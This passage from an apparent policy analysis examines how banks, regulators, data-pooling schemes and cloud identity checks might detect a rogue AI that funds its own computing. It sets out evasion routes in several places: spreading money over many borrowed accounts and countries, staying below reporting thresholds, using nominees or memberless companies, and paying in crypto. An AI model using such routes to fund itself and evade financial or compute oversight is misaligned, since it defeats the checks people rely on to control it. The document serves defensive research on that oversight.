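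Publishing such guesses could do harm. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, so a bank that received a vague warning about AI might report too many customers rather than too few. The extra reports would make the useful ones harder to find and could lead banks to avoid customers who use AI agents. FATF adds that criminals could train AI systems on published typologies and learn to avoid the red flags. FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, which could partly avoid this problem. But an advisory would need to reach thousands of banks to be much use, and keeping it secret from all of their software suppliers and staff would be hard.

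Before issuing new red flags, regulators could at least discard the worst ones by asking banks to test each proposed flag on accounts known to belong to legitimate agents.

As a more modest first step, Arnold recommends that FATF revise its standards so that countries explicitly assess how vulnerable their financial sectors are to autonomous agents. This would extend an existing duty, since FATF already expects firms to assess the risks of new technologies. Countries could make this assessment before any case is confirmed, but it wouldn't give bank analysts anything specific to look for.

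An early notice might be more useful if it described a situation instead of a pattern of payments. Suppose the design company calls its bank to report that its purchasing agent has bought servers nobody approved. The bank's staff would probably treat this as a billing dispute or a stolen password. A short notice could tell them to ask whether the agent was still running, keep the payment records and pass the call to someone who understood the risk. FinCEN could also give banks a phrase to include in their reports, as it did in its October alert on foreign agents, so that its analysts could find similar reports from different banks with one search. Such a notice would help most when an operator had already seen that something was wrong, and nobody would have to guess what a rogue AI's payments look like.

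## Whether reporting rules cover lawful money controlled by an AI

A bank that discovered an AI saving money from honest work would usually have no legal duty to report it. Most reporting laws depend on a suspected crime, and freelance programming isn't a crime, even when an AI does it. The US rule also covers some transactions that make no sense for the customer, even if no crime is suspected.

### Four legal tests

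Suppose the design company spends $9,000 renting servers, which it has never done before. The US rule in the eCFR covers out-of-character payments that a bank can't explain, so the company's bank can have a duty to report this one without suspecting a particular crime. If the owner explains that a client has ordered an animated film, the bank probably doesn't have to report the payment.

It is less clear whether a bank must report a payment that is strange but obviously legal. The rule begins by describing reportable transactions as relevant to "a possible violation of law or regulation", which suggests the bank doesn't have to. But the rule then lists unexplained, out-of-character transactions separately from those involving illegal money, which suggests a transaction can be reportable just because it is strange. A cautious bank would probably file. Even for a voluntary report on a smaller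 sum, the bank must believe the transaction is relevant to a possible violation.

The UK test has no equivalent provision for odd payments. Under *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002), people who work in banks and other regulated businesses must report if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that "another person is engaged in money laundering". The duty applies only if they also have information that could help to identify that person or find the money. The government's notes on the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) explain that laundering means handling the proceeds of any criminal conduct. Guidance from 2021 allows prosecutors to charge someone for not reporting even if there is too little evidence that any laundering took place, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Banks therefore have a reason to report weak suspicions, but those suspicions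 must still be about criminal money.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires firms to report funds or activities of any amount if they suspect a link to criminal activity, even if the money isn't the proceeds of a crime. If a bank suspected that an AI was spending lawful earnings on a cyberattack, it would have to report it. The duty doesn't cover every breach of the law because, as Springlex's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024) shows, the regulation takes its definition of criminal activity mainly from a 2018 directive, which broadly covers a list of named crimes and any offence that can carry more than a year in prison.

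FATF's standard is the narrowest of the four. According to *FATF Recommendation 20*, from FATF's Caribbean counterpart CFATF, countries should require firms to report funds they suspect are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorist financing. A country can meet that standard without requiring any reports on an AI's lawful earnings.

The table shows how the four tests apply to the three cases, assuming the bank has noticed the payments but knows of no false identity or other offence.

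| Test case | US bank rule | UK section 330 | EU regulation | FATF Recommendation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | Required from $5,000; permitted below | Required | Required | Required |
| Earned money | Neither if the payments suit the business; required from $5,000 if they are out of character and unexplained | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Authorised account | Required from $5,000 if the payments are out of character and unexplained | Neither, until the bank suspects laundering | Neither, until the bank suspects a crime | Neither, until the bank suspects criminal proceeds |

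If the operator complains to its bank about a purchase nobody approved, the bank will probably suspect a stolen password, which is a crime. Once the operator establishes that its own agent made the purchase from an account it was authorised to use, that suspicion weakens, and so may the duty to report. An employee who secretly spent company money on private servers would probably be guilty of fraud or theft, but an AI that did the same might not be, because criminal law generally requires a person, or a company acting through people, with a guilty state of mind. The US rule works better here. The operator has explained who made the payment but not what it was for, so the bank could still conclude that it had no business purpose.

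The same problem exists in theory when an AI steals, since there may be no human thief, but it should matter much less in practice. A bank that receives a complaint from a victim will assume that a person is responsible, and under the law that suspicion is enough to require a report.

### Where an offence might come from

An AI that earned its money lawfully could still break the law, or lead a human helper to break it, in getting and using an account.

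False identity is the clearest example. An EU bank that can't complete its identity checks must refuse the transaction, end the relationship and consider filing a report. If the failed checks raise suspicion, it must file one. In the United States, deceiving a bank to open an account can be a crime, and forged papers would make it hard for the bank to find a reasonable explanation for the payments. The UK position is less certain because a forged passport doesn't automatically turn later earnings into the proceeds of crime. There might be a separate fraud if clients paid only because they believed a particular qualified person was doing the work.

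Nominees, who hold money or positions on someone else's behalf, are harder for reporting rules to cover. Acting as a nominee is generally legal. The EU regulation requires nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for, but that duty concerns companies and wouldn't cover a freelancer who lends an AI a personal account. EU banks must also identify any "natural persons" who benefit from a customer's transactions. An AI isn't a natural person, so a freelancer who answered the bank truthfully would have nobody to name. A freelancer who lied might commit an offence, but the bank would need some reason to doubt the answer.

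Reporting rules would cover money from some kinds of work because doing that work without a licence is a crime. In the United States, running a money-transmitting business without a licence is a federal crime. If an AI converted crypto for paying customers through a helper's account, its fees could be criminal proceeds even if every customer was satisfied. Freelance programming needs no licence, so its earnings would not be covered on this ground. The account holder might also fail to declare the income for tax, though a bank rarely sees its customers' tax returns.

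These offences would catch careless arrangements more often than dangerous ones. A helper who used a genuine passport, declared the income and did only programming work would commit none of them. Even if a bank filed a report, it would probably describe forged papers or missing licences, and its readers would not learn that an AI controlled the money.

### Who the customer is

When software operates an account, the customer is still the person or company named on it. Banks treat an AI agent much like payroll software, as a tool the customer has chosen to use.

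The EU regulation comes close to covering this. A bank must identify any person who claims to act for a customer and check that the customer has authorised them. It must also repeat its identity checks if it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or an authorised representative. An agent that logs in with a freelancer's password isn't obviously a "person", but its behaviour might well make the bank doubt who it is dealing with. The bank would then ask the freelancer for proof of identity, which the freelancer could provide.

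When the customer is a company, US banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company whose AI made every decision would still have to name a human, perhaps a director who only signed the forms. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) distinguishes verifying a person's identity from establishing that the person owns or controls the company. A bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on that information.

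### Companies without human members

Some legal scholars think an AI could do without the human director. Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, made this argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible form of American company whose owners are called members. A founder could create an LLC, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, transfer the program and some money to the company, and then resign as its only member. The company could still legally own property and make contracts, and the program would direct it.

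A widely copied model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this provision. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubted that courts would accept it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the danger went beyond this one technique. His paper *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that programs could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. It also argues that regulation would fail because companies can easily move between jurisdictions, and governments compete to attract them and often can't tell who controls them. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. If he is right, existing reporting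 rules would cover more of their money than if they earned it lawfully.

In practice, a company with no humans would struggle to open a bank account, because it would have nobody to name as the person in charge. It could hold crypto in its own wallet or pay someone to be its director, but with a director it would no longer need Bayern's technique. For a bank, the dispute over memberless companies therefore matters less than the ordinary problem of a human director who doesn't actually control the company.

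The United States has made it harder to check such claims. Since an interim rule in March 2025, FinCEN has exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that only certain foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, and only their non-American owners. A bank's file may now be the only record of who supposedly runs a domestic company. The old reports would not have exposed an AI behind a human nominee, but investigators could have used them to find other companies with the same nominee.

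The EU, by contrast, will require more disclosure from July 2027. A company that can't identify any beneficial owner, meaning a human who ultimately owns or controls it, must give a central register a statement explaining why and the names of its senior managers. Investigators looking for a company like Bayern's could start with those statements, but they would also find many ordinary companies in which no shareholder owns enough to count as a beneficial owner.

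Banks themselves may ask companies about their ownership slightly less often. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making permanent an exemption that spares banks from repeating the ownership check each time an existing company customer opens another account. Banks could also get ownership information from third parties if the customer certified it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

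### Reform in the United States

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, the internal policies and controls that each financial firm must maintain. The stated aim is to "ultimately reduce compliance burden", as Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) reports, and the rules would encourage firms to give more attention to higher risks and less to lower ones. FinCEN also accepts that a firm can't detect every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

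The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Morrison Foerster reports that the Fed's supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. The Fed's and FinCEN's rules were still proposals in late October, and FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after it issued a final version.

The proposal doesn't change the legal test for SARs. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists changes to SARs and currency reports among the reforms the proposal doesn't cover. The STREAMLINE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would raise the floor from $5,000 to $10,000, doubling the roughly seven months a cheap agent can run before its spending reaches the floor. The floor was still $5,000 in August 2026.

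Other changes point towards less reporting. Investment advisers, who might one day manage an AI's savings, won't have to file SARs until 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026). The cross-border plan that FinCEN dropped in November would have lowered the record-keeping threshold from $3,000 to $250 for some transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Even then, an agent that costs $168 a week to run could have paid a foreign server company weekly and stayed under the threshold.

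Together, the reforms would probably lead banks to file fewer reports of unusual but lawful activity. Banks file many of these reports partly because they fear criticism from examiners, and the new rules would reduce that fear. Banks could also easily rate a small software business with steady income and no complaints as low risk. Reports could instead increase if banks decided that accounts run by AI agents were high risk, but the proposals contain no instruction to do so.

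### Ways to extend the duty

Guidance would be the quickest way to get more reports. FinCEN could tell banks that when an operator can't explain what its agent bought, the payment may have no business purpose and the bank may need to report it. FinCEN could also add rogue AI to its national priorities. Under the April proposal, banks would have to consider those priorities in their risk assessments.

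The EU also has chances to address AI-controlled money. AMLA, its new anti-money-laundering authority, must publish guidelines on signs of suspicious activity by 10 July 2027. In July 2026 it consulted on a standard format for reports (Regulation Tomorrow, *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions*, 2026), so it may still have time to include a field for suspected AI control. National FIUs will be able to warn firms about risky types of transaction (Springlex, *Article 26 Alerts to obliged entities*, 2024). But the EU test for reporting requires a link to crime, which guidance can't remove, so guidance would help little with lawful earnings.

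A targeted order could require firms to report payments even when they suspect nothing. FinCEN already issues geographic targeting orders, which require certain firms in a particular area to file extra reports for a limited time. One current order, in force until 1 March 2027, requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. A similar order might require banks to report every payment for computing that fits a set description, including lawful ones.

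However, geography is a poor way to define the search because a rogue AI could rent servers anywhere. The number of reports could also be very large. If a million agent accounts each made one reportable payment a month, banks would file 12 million reports a year, two and a half times the number of SARs that US firms filed in fiscal year 2025. An order would be more useful once investigators had linked a rogue AI to a particular server company, because it could then cover only payments to that company.

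A legislature could bring some of this money within the reporting rules by making it a crime to let an AI control an account without a named person who is responsible for it. The UK, EU and FATF tests all depend on crime, so their wording could stay the same. In the EU, the offence would have to carry a long enough sentence to count as criminal activity. A bank would still need some reason to suspect that the named person wasn't in charge.

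### Objections to reporting lawful conduct

Financial records reveal a great deal about people's lives, so a duty to report lawful conduct raises privacy objections. US courts have mostly accepted bank reporting. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records. But when the court upheld the main reporting law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), Justice Powell warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. The court has since protected some records held by companies, notably phone-location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A challenge to a broad new duty would therefore have some chance of success.

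Supporters can reply that banks already report lawful conduct, such as large cash deposits. That precedent supports reporting lawful activity, but a bank can't identify AI control of an account as easily as it can a $10,000 cash deposit. A duty to report AI control would therefore depend on guesses, many of them wrong.

A related objection is that rules should not single people out for what they are instead of what they have done. FinCEN's November proposal would confirm that banks may ask about the immigration status of a company's owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) raises concerns about discrimination and warns that Congress or a future administration may question why banks collected this information. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because using an agent is a choice, unlike many characteristics that discrimination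 law protects. But some disabled people may depend on agents to manage their money, and a rule against agents would affect them most.

The due-process objection is that customers can't answer a secret report. The US rule also protects the bank from liability for filing it, so an innocent company may have no way to correct a mistake. Defenders answer that a report isn't a finding of guilt and doesn't freeze the account. Morrison Foerster reports that regulators also confirmed in September 2026 that banks may discuss the underlying facts with customers and ask about a payment's purpose. This helps the customer only if the bank chooses to ask.

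These objections are much weaker when the operator reports the problem. If the design company reported its own agent to the bank, it would already know the facts and would want the authorities to have them. The bank might still hesitate, because the US protection covers reports of possible violations of law, and the agent may not have violated any. The EU protects firms that report in good faith without knowing precisely what the crime was (Springlex's *Article 72 Disclosure to FIU* (2024)), but this protection applies to reports made under its existing rules, which also concern suspected crime. A short amendment could protect banks that pass on an operator's warning. It would do little in the earned-money case, where the account holder may not know that anything is wrong, or may be helping the AI on purpose.

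## Trials of pooling data across banks

Reporting rules apply to what one bank can see, and a rogue AI could spread its money so that no bank sees much of it. Suppose an AI does freelance work through 200 accounts in different people's names, ten at each of 20 banks. Each account receives $1,000 a month and sends $900 of it to one of five small companies that the AI controls. The companies spend the money on servers.

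Each bank sees ten freelancers with modest incomes, and no more than two of them pay the same company. An analyst who noticed the payments might attribute them to a debt or a business partnership. A bank that holds one of the companies' accounts sees 40 people each paying in $900 a month, much like the clients of a small accountancy firm. Someone who combined the records of all 20 banks would see 200 people paying nine-tenths of their income to five companies, which together spend $180,000 a month on computing.

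The joined records would show that the accounts are connected, but an investigator would probably suspect a gang or an exploitative employer before suspecting an AI. The result also depends on the five companies. If each account paid a large server company directly, the 200 accounts would not stand out among its thousands of other customers.

### Ways of joining the records

The simplest method is to share alerts. A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer tells other banks or asks what they know. In the example, if each account had a 1% chance of setting off an alert in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert would be 87%. The bank could then ask about the company that the account paid, and the company's bank would find 39 more accounts. But this works only if the first bank takes its alert seriously, and most alerts on ordinary freelancers are false.

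A central transaction graph works without anyone first suspecting an account. Banks send their payment records to one place, where software draws each account as a point and each payment as a line, then looks for unusual shapes. This method could find all 200 accounts at once, but it also collects the payment records of millions of innocent people.

Federated learning lets banks train a shared model without moving their data. Each bank trains the model on its own customers and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server, which combines them. A bank can benefit from patterns found at other banks, but it still applies the model only to its own payments, so it would still see the same ten ordinary freelancers.

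Encrypted matching lets an analyst connect an account's payments across banks without knowing whose account it is. Every bank replaces account numbers with codes using the same secret method, so an account gets the same code everywhere. Homomorphic encryption goes further and allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. Neither method makes customers anonymous, because whoever holds the key or the original list can still identify them.

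### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023) compared several of these methods on simulated payments. It comes from the BIS Innovation Hub, the research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The simulation covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses who used 29 financial institutions in six countries, and it included two kinds of money laundering. In one, money spreads out through layers of accounts and comes together again at the end. In the other, called smurfing, launderers split cash into deposits small enough to avoid reporting rules.

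Fixed rules applied separately at each bank found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, a model that learns from how accounts are connected, found about 80% when it was given payments across all six countries.

That threefold improvement came from both a better model and more data. Machine-learning models restricted to one bank's data found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so pooling perhaps raised detection from a little over 50% to 80%. Pooling made a larger difference to false alarms. For every 100 false alarms that the rules produced, most of the trained models produced about 60 with data from one bank at a time and about 25 with national data.

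The team then repeated the test with privacy protection, encrypting the account identifiers and adding random noise to the payment details. It had hoped to encrypt everything homomorphically, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory.

| Arrangement | What leaves the bank | Launderers found | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at each bank | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
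| National pool | Protected payments, within the country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| International pool | Protected payments, across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools that train a model together | Protected payments within the country; model adjustments across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning only | Model adjustments | Below 70% | 40% |

Privacy protection therefore reduced detection in the international pool by about five percentage points. Federated learning alone found many individual launderers but tended to miss the links between them, which an investigator would need in order to find the other 199 accounts.

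### Project Hertha

Pooling helped much less in a later simulation that gave the banks a stronger starting point. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England and published in June 2025, simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types.

Hertha tested whether the operator of a payment system, which carries transfers between banks, could help the banks. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. Each bank saw all its own customers' transactions, including cash and card payments. The operator and the banks used the same kind of machine-learning model, and each flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

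| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Types left out of the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

On average, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts with the operator's help. This figure is probably a better guide to what pooling adds than Aurora's headline figure, because many banks already use machine learning. The operator's help doubled the accuracy of detection for some schemes that spread across many accounts and banks, but it helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or moved money partly in cash.

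The gain was about a quarter for the types left out of training. That result matters most for rogue AI, since nobody has examples of it to train on, but the new types weren't entirely unfamiliar. The team describes one as a "stack", the same shape as a type in the training data, and the new types shared warning signs with the trained ones, such as large cash deposits and money that moves on quickly. Models that had no past cases and only looked for anomalies found just 5% of the accounts in the new schemes, and between 92% and 95% of their flags were wrong.

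Even the best of these results would mean mostly false alarms if the target were very rare. About 1% of the accounts in Hertha's training data were illicit. If the same share of its test accounts were illicit, the banks and operator together wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate accounts. With ten rogue accounts in a million, as in the earlier example, about 0.1% of the accounts they flagged would be rogue, even if a rogue AI were as easy to spot as a simulated launderer.

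### Singapore's COSMIC

Live schemes mostly share much less than the simulations did. In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, which MAS (2024) called the first centralised platform for sharing customer information among financial institutions to combat money laundering and related crimes. Six large commercial banks take part, focusing at first on misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

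Banks may use COSMIC to share information on customers who show red flags, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, but they don't send it all their payments. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023* explains that Singapore's financial intelligence unit can also see and use what the banks share.

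According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), COSMIC led the banks in its first year to file 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, covering S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion), to close 1,152 accounts, and to put another 91 customers under closer watch. Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, adds that the data sharing exposed two suspicious networks.

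The reports are good evidence that sharing data changes what banks do, since the banks would not otherwise have filed them. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because neither source gives the number of closed accounts that belonged to innocent customers or the number of networks the banks missed. The two networks are the most relevant result for a search that depends on finding one controller behind many accounts, but two is too few to estimate a success rate.

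The 200 freelancers would probably not appear in COSMIC, because none of them shows a red flag. The five companies might, if one of their banks suspected they were shells. The authorities plan to add more banks and more kinds of crime within two years, according to Fintech News Singapore, but more members wouldn't help if no bank had a reason to share a name in the first place.

Singapore is also trying methods closer to the simulations. In May 2026, MAS (2026) announced a trial that combines past transactions from five banks, with coded account numbers, to train models that detect scams. Error rates from this trial would be more informative than those from another simulation, because the payments are real. Separately, the police are testing a shared list that banks in the trials have already used to find and disrupt scam accounts nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's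 *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A list like that could expose more of a rogue AI's accounts if the AI was stealing, but not if it was earning its money, because none of its accounts would be on the list to begin with.

### American and European rules

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Under section 314(a), by contrast, the Treasury sends banks the names of suspects. Sharing under 314(b) is voluntary, and firms that take part register with FinCEN. The law protects them from being sued for sharing if they follow its rules. Firms mostly share information directly with each other, so there is no central graph to search and no simple way to measure what the exchanges achieve.

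A bank that suspected one of the five companies could use Section 314(b) to ask the freelancers' banks about them. If only half of the 20 banks had registered, it could learn about only half the accounts. It would also have to suspect money laundering first, and it might never do so if the earnings were lawful.

Five Dutch banks went further in 2020, founding Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to analyse their business customers' payments together, with identities coded. TMNL was close to Aurora's national pool, and Aurora's team cited it as an example of the approach. In 2024 the banks decided to end the joint monitoring because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation would not allow it to continue in the same form. The closure is therefore little evidence about how well the monitoring worked.

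The EU regulation will still allow partnerships for sharing information, but Article 75 lets banks exchange information only about customers who seem to present a higher risk, or whose risk they need more information to judge. Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts. A bank must make its own assessment before it acts against a customer based on information from another bank.

European and Singaporean rules therefore protect ordinary customers by keeping their data out of the exchange, and a careful rogue AI would look like an ordinary customer. Aurora's largest gains came from pooling everyone's payments, which these rules restrict. A legislature could permit such pooling, but it would have to justify it mainly as a way to fight money laundering and fraud, the only crimes against which anyone has measured a benefit.

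### Simulated launderers and real AIs

Simulations have an advantage over live schemes because their designers know which accounts are illicit and can count the ones a method misses. They can also compare several methods fairly by running them on the same payments, which no real bank could easily do.

The simulated criminal accounts in these trials behave as the designers imagined. Hertha's team modelled its simulated laundering schemes on published reports and expert advice because its source data contained no labelled criminal networks. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, took a similar approach in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, adding invented laundering to artificial data based on real bank records. Aurora's designers also assumed that no bank's records had gaps and that criminals didn't change their habits. The BIS Innovation Hub itself concluded from Aurora that real-world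 trials were essential.

An AI's network might differ from the simulated ones in ways that affect whether the models detect it. Aurora's schemes lasted at most 14 days, and the sum shrank at each step because the helpers took a cut. Several of Hertha's schemes involved large amounts of cash, which software can't deposit without human help. Launderers also move money quickly to get it away from the crime, but an AI that earned its money would have no such reason to hurry and could leave it in the same accounts for months.

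The AI in the opening example would still leave one trace that models trained on laundering might detect, because its money converges on a few accounts, as launderers' money does. The AI could avoid this by letting each copy earn and spend separately, but it then couldn't buy anything that one copy couldn't afford. Hertha's data contained no business accounts, so its results don't show how a model would treat payments to the five companies or to a server firm.

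If the AI were stealing, its network would probably look much more like the simulated ones, and pooling should help about as much as it does with human thieves. Pooling would help little if the AI were using an account it was authorised to use, since there may be only one account at one bank.

Pooled records could be most useful once someone has found an account that an AI is using. Hertha's report suggests tracing outwards from a confirmed case as a next step, though the team didn't test it. Suppose one of the 200 freelancers told the police that an AI was using their account. With a central graph, an analyst could follow the $900 payments to the company, find the 39 others who paid it, and then look for other companies that spent their income in the same way.

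### Payments that leave the pool

A national pool covers only one country's banks. In Aurora, national models could find only the part of a laundering network inside their own borders. If the AI divided its 200 accounts evenly among ten countries, each pool would contain 20 of them. An international pool would solve this, but Aurora's team acknowledged that laws on privacy and on keeping data within a country would make one hard to build. The team's compromise, in which countries train a model together but keep their payment data at home, would not connect the ten groups.

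Money can also leave the banks. Aurora's simulated crypto firms received many payments, but the data showed little of what they sent out, a choice the team made to reflect firms in loosely regulated countries. If the five companies bought crypto, the pooled data would show the money only as far as the exchange, and an analyst would have to trace it further by grouping wallets on the blockchain. If an AI was paid in crypto and rented servers with it, those payments would never appear in the pooled data.

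Even when payments stay within the banking system, pooled data would show that the server company received $180,000 a month, but not what the machines were running.

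## Combining payment data with records of computing purchases

A company that rents out servers can see how many machines a customer has, when each one started and which internet addresses they contact, none of which a bank can see. A rogue AI needs computers to run on, so its computing purchases may reveal more than anything else it buys.

A cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, can also stop the machines. If a bank freezes the customer's card, the servers may keep running until a bill goes unpaid. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

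### Five partial records

Suppose a rogue AI works as a freelance programmer through a real person's account. At 10:00 one Monday a client pays $600. Four minutes later the account's card pays a cloud provider $150. At 10:06 the provider starts a fourth server for this customer, and at 10:09 the new server begins sending requests to a company that sells access to an AI model. The same thing happens after each of the next five client payments.

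| Firm | What it usually records | What it sees in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | Customer's name, merchant, amount and time; also income, if it holds the main account | A programmer who pays for cloud services |
| Cloud provider | Account details, payment method, machines rented, logins, addresses contacted | A small customer that adds a server now and then |
| AI model provider | Account details, time and origin of requests, amount of text processed, often the text itself | A developer whose use is growing |
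| Domain registrar | Contact details, payment method, where the web address points | One web address with no website |
| Data centre | The tenant's name, floor space, power use, visitors to the building | The cloud provider's normal power use |

None of these firms has much reason to be suspicious. But someone who combined their records would see that each client's payment funded another working copy of the software within ten minutes, and that no person had logged in to any of the accounts for two months.

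An honest start-up could produce the same records if its software rented more servers whenever it could afford them. In the earlier example of a million agent accounts, ten were rogue and 2,000 belonged to companies that ran automated research on rented servers. If the combined search flagged all of these accounts, its precision would be about 0.5%. Suppose the search then excluded every account that a person had logged in to during the past month. If this removed 95% of the start-ups' accounts and none of the rogue ones, 110 accounts would remain, ten of them rogue, and precision would rise to 9%.

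These numbers are invented, and the login test would fail if the freelancer who lent the AI an account sometimes logged in to check the balance. But at half an hour per account, even the longer list would take only about 1,000 hours to check, a fifth of the time needed for the 10,009 flags in the original example.

### Traffic to AI model providers

Many agents don't run their own AI model. They send each step of their reasoning to a model provider, which runs the model on specialised hardware and charges for the text it processes. Bollinger and colleagues concluded from their interviews that traffic to these providers is the most reliable place to detect a rogue AI. A cybersecurity director told them that a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. They reason that few companies run such models, so an agent that relies on one has to contact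 one of those companies.

The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". That is largely one person's judgement, and nobody has tested the strategy on a rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues rate its value as high but its feasibility as medium. They accept that ordinary developers send so much of the same traffic that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. They also suggest that outsiders could monitor it without special access, but acknowledge elsewhere that most of the relevant data isn't public.

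An internet company can usually see that a server contacted a model provider, but it can't read the requests because the connection is encrypted. The model provider often can, so it has a better chance of noticing an agent that is planning how to pay for its next server, though some providers let business customers turn off logging of their requests. The bank sees only a charge. By the study's estimate, a very active agent might spend about $75 a day on a model, or $2,250 a month, which is a plausible bill for a small software firm.

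Bollinger and colleagues see a more modest role for financial data, treating odd bills, computing purchases and cryptocurrency flows as a complement to traffic monitoring. They consider unusual automated requests to cloud and financial services useful for screening, but not a priority, because the false-alarm rate is high and the data are hard to get.

They also call for dedicated research on the financial traces that autonomous agents leave. Stolen computing, misused company accounts and pseudonymous payments would each leave different traces, and nobody has established which of these traces an investigator could detect. The studies of x402 payments cover only a small part of this subject.

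### Whether payments for computing are easy to stop

AI safety researchers debated online whether a rogue AI would find it harder to get money or to spend it. One argued that it would be hard to stop the AI from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. If that is right, monitors should concentrate on the companies that sell computing, since the monitors would not need to know where the money came from.

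Another researcher replied that this would mean controlling the rental of single machines with eight advanced chips, which seemed quite difficult. By a rough calculation in the exchange, even a very large model might run on 8 to 12 of these machines. One participant reported renting three the week before without an identity check.

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 8 to 12 machines would cost about $93,000 to $140,000 a month. The network of 200 freelance accounts in the earlier example spent $180,000 a month on servers, so it could run one copy of a very large model. A single freelancer's income would not cover that, so an AI with one such account would have to use a smaller model or pay a model provider. Using a provider would produce the traffic that Bollinger and colleagues want to monitor.

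The objection about small rentals is serious for early warning because a rogue AI would probably start small. Controls on large purchases could limit its growth but still not reveal that it existed.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government should make providers of large amounts of computing check their customers as banks do. A provider would record a company's registration, directors and owners, ask what it wanted the computing for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. If the source of the company's money was unclear, the provider could demand an explanation and might cut the company off if it gave none. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also considered that a customer might be an AI model seeking more computing to copy itself, as a computer worm might, and recommended making sure that customers are legitimate legal entities.

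Their checks would probably miss most rogue AIs, however, because the suggested threshold is so high. The checks would start at the amount of computing used to train a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At $180,000 a month, the network of freelance accounts would take about 23 years to spend that much. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with companies that train new models and largely excluded the running of existing ones. They chose a high threshold because checking everyone would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful.

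In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed checks on smaller customers too, but mainly foreign ones. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the main duties in *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. American cloud providers would keep track of who all their customers were, verify the identities of foreign ones and make sure that foreign resellers ran similar programmes. They would also have to report foreign customers whose purchases could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

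A rogue AI that used an American freelancer's account would avoid the identity check on foreign customers, and one that rented servers only to run itself would not trigger the report on training. The bureau would also lack jurisdiction over cloud companies outside the United States, according to CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged the bureau to agree common requirements with allied countries.

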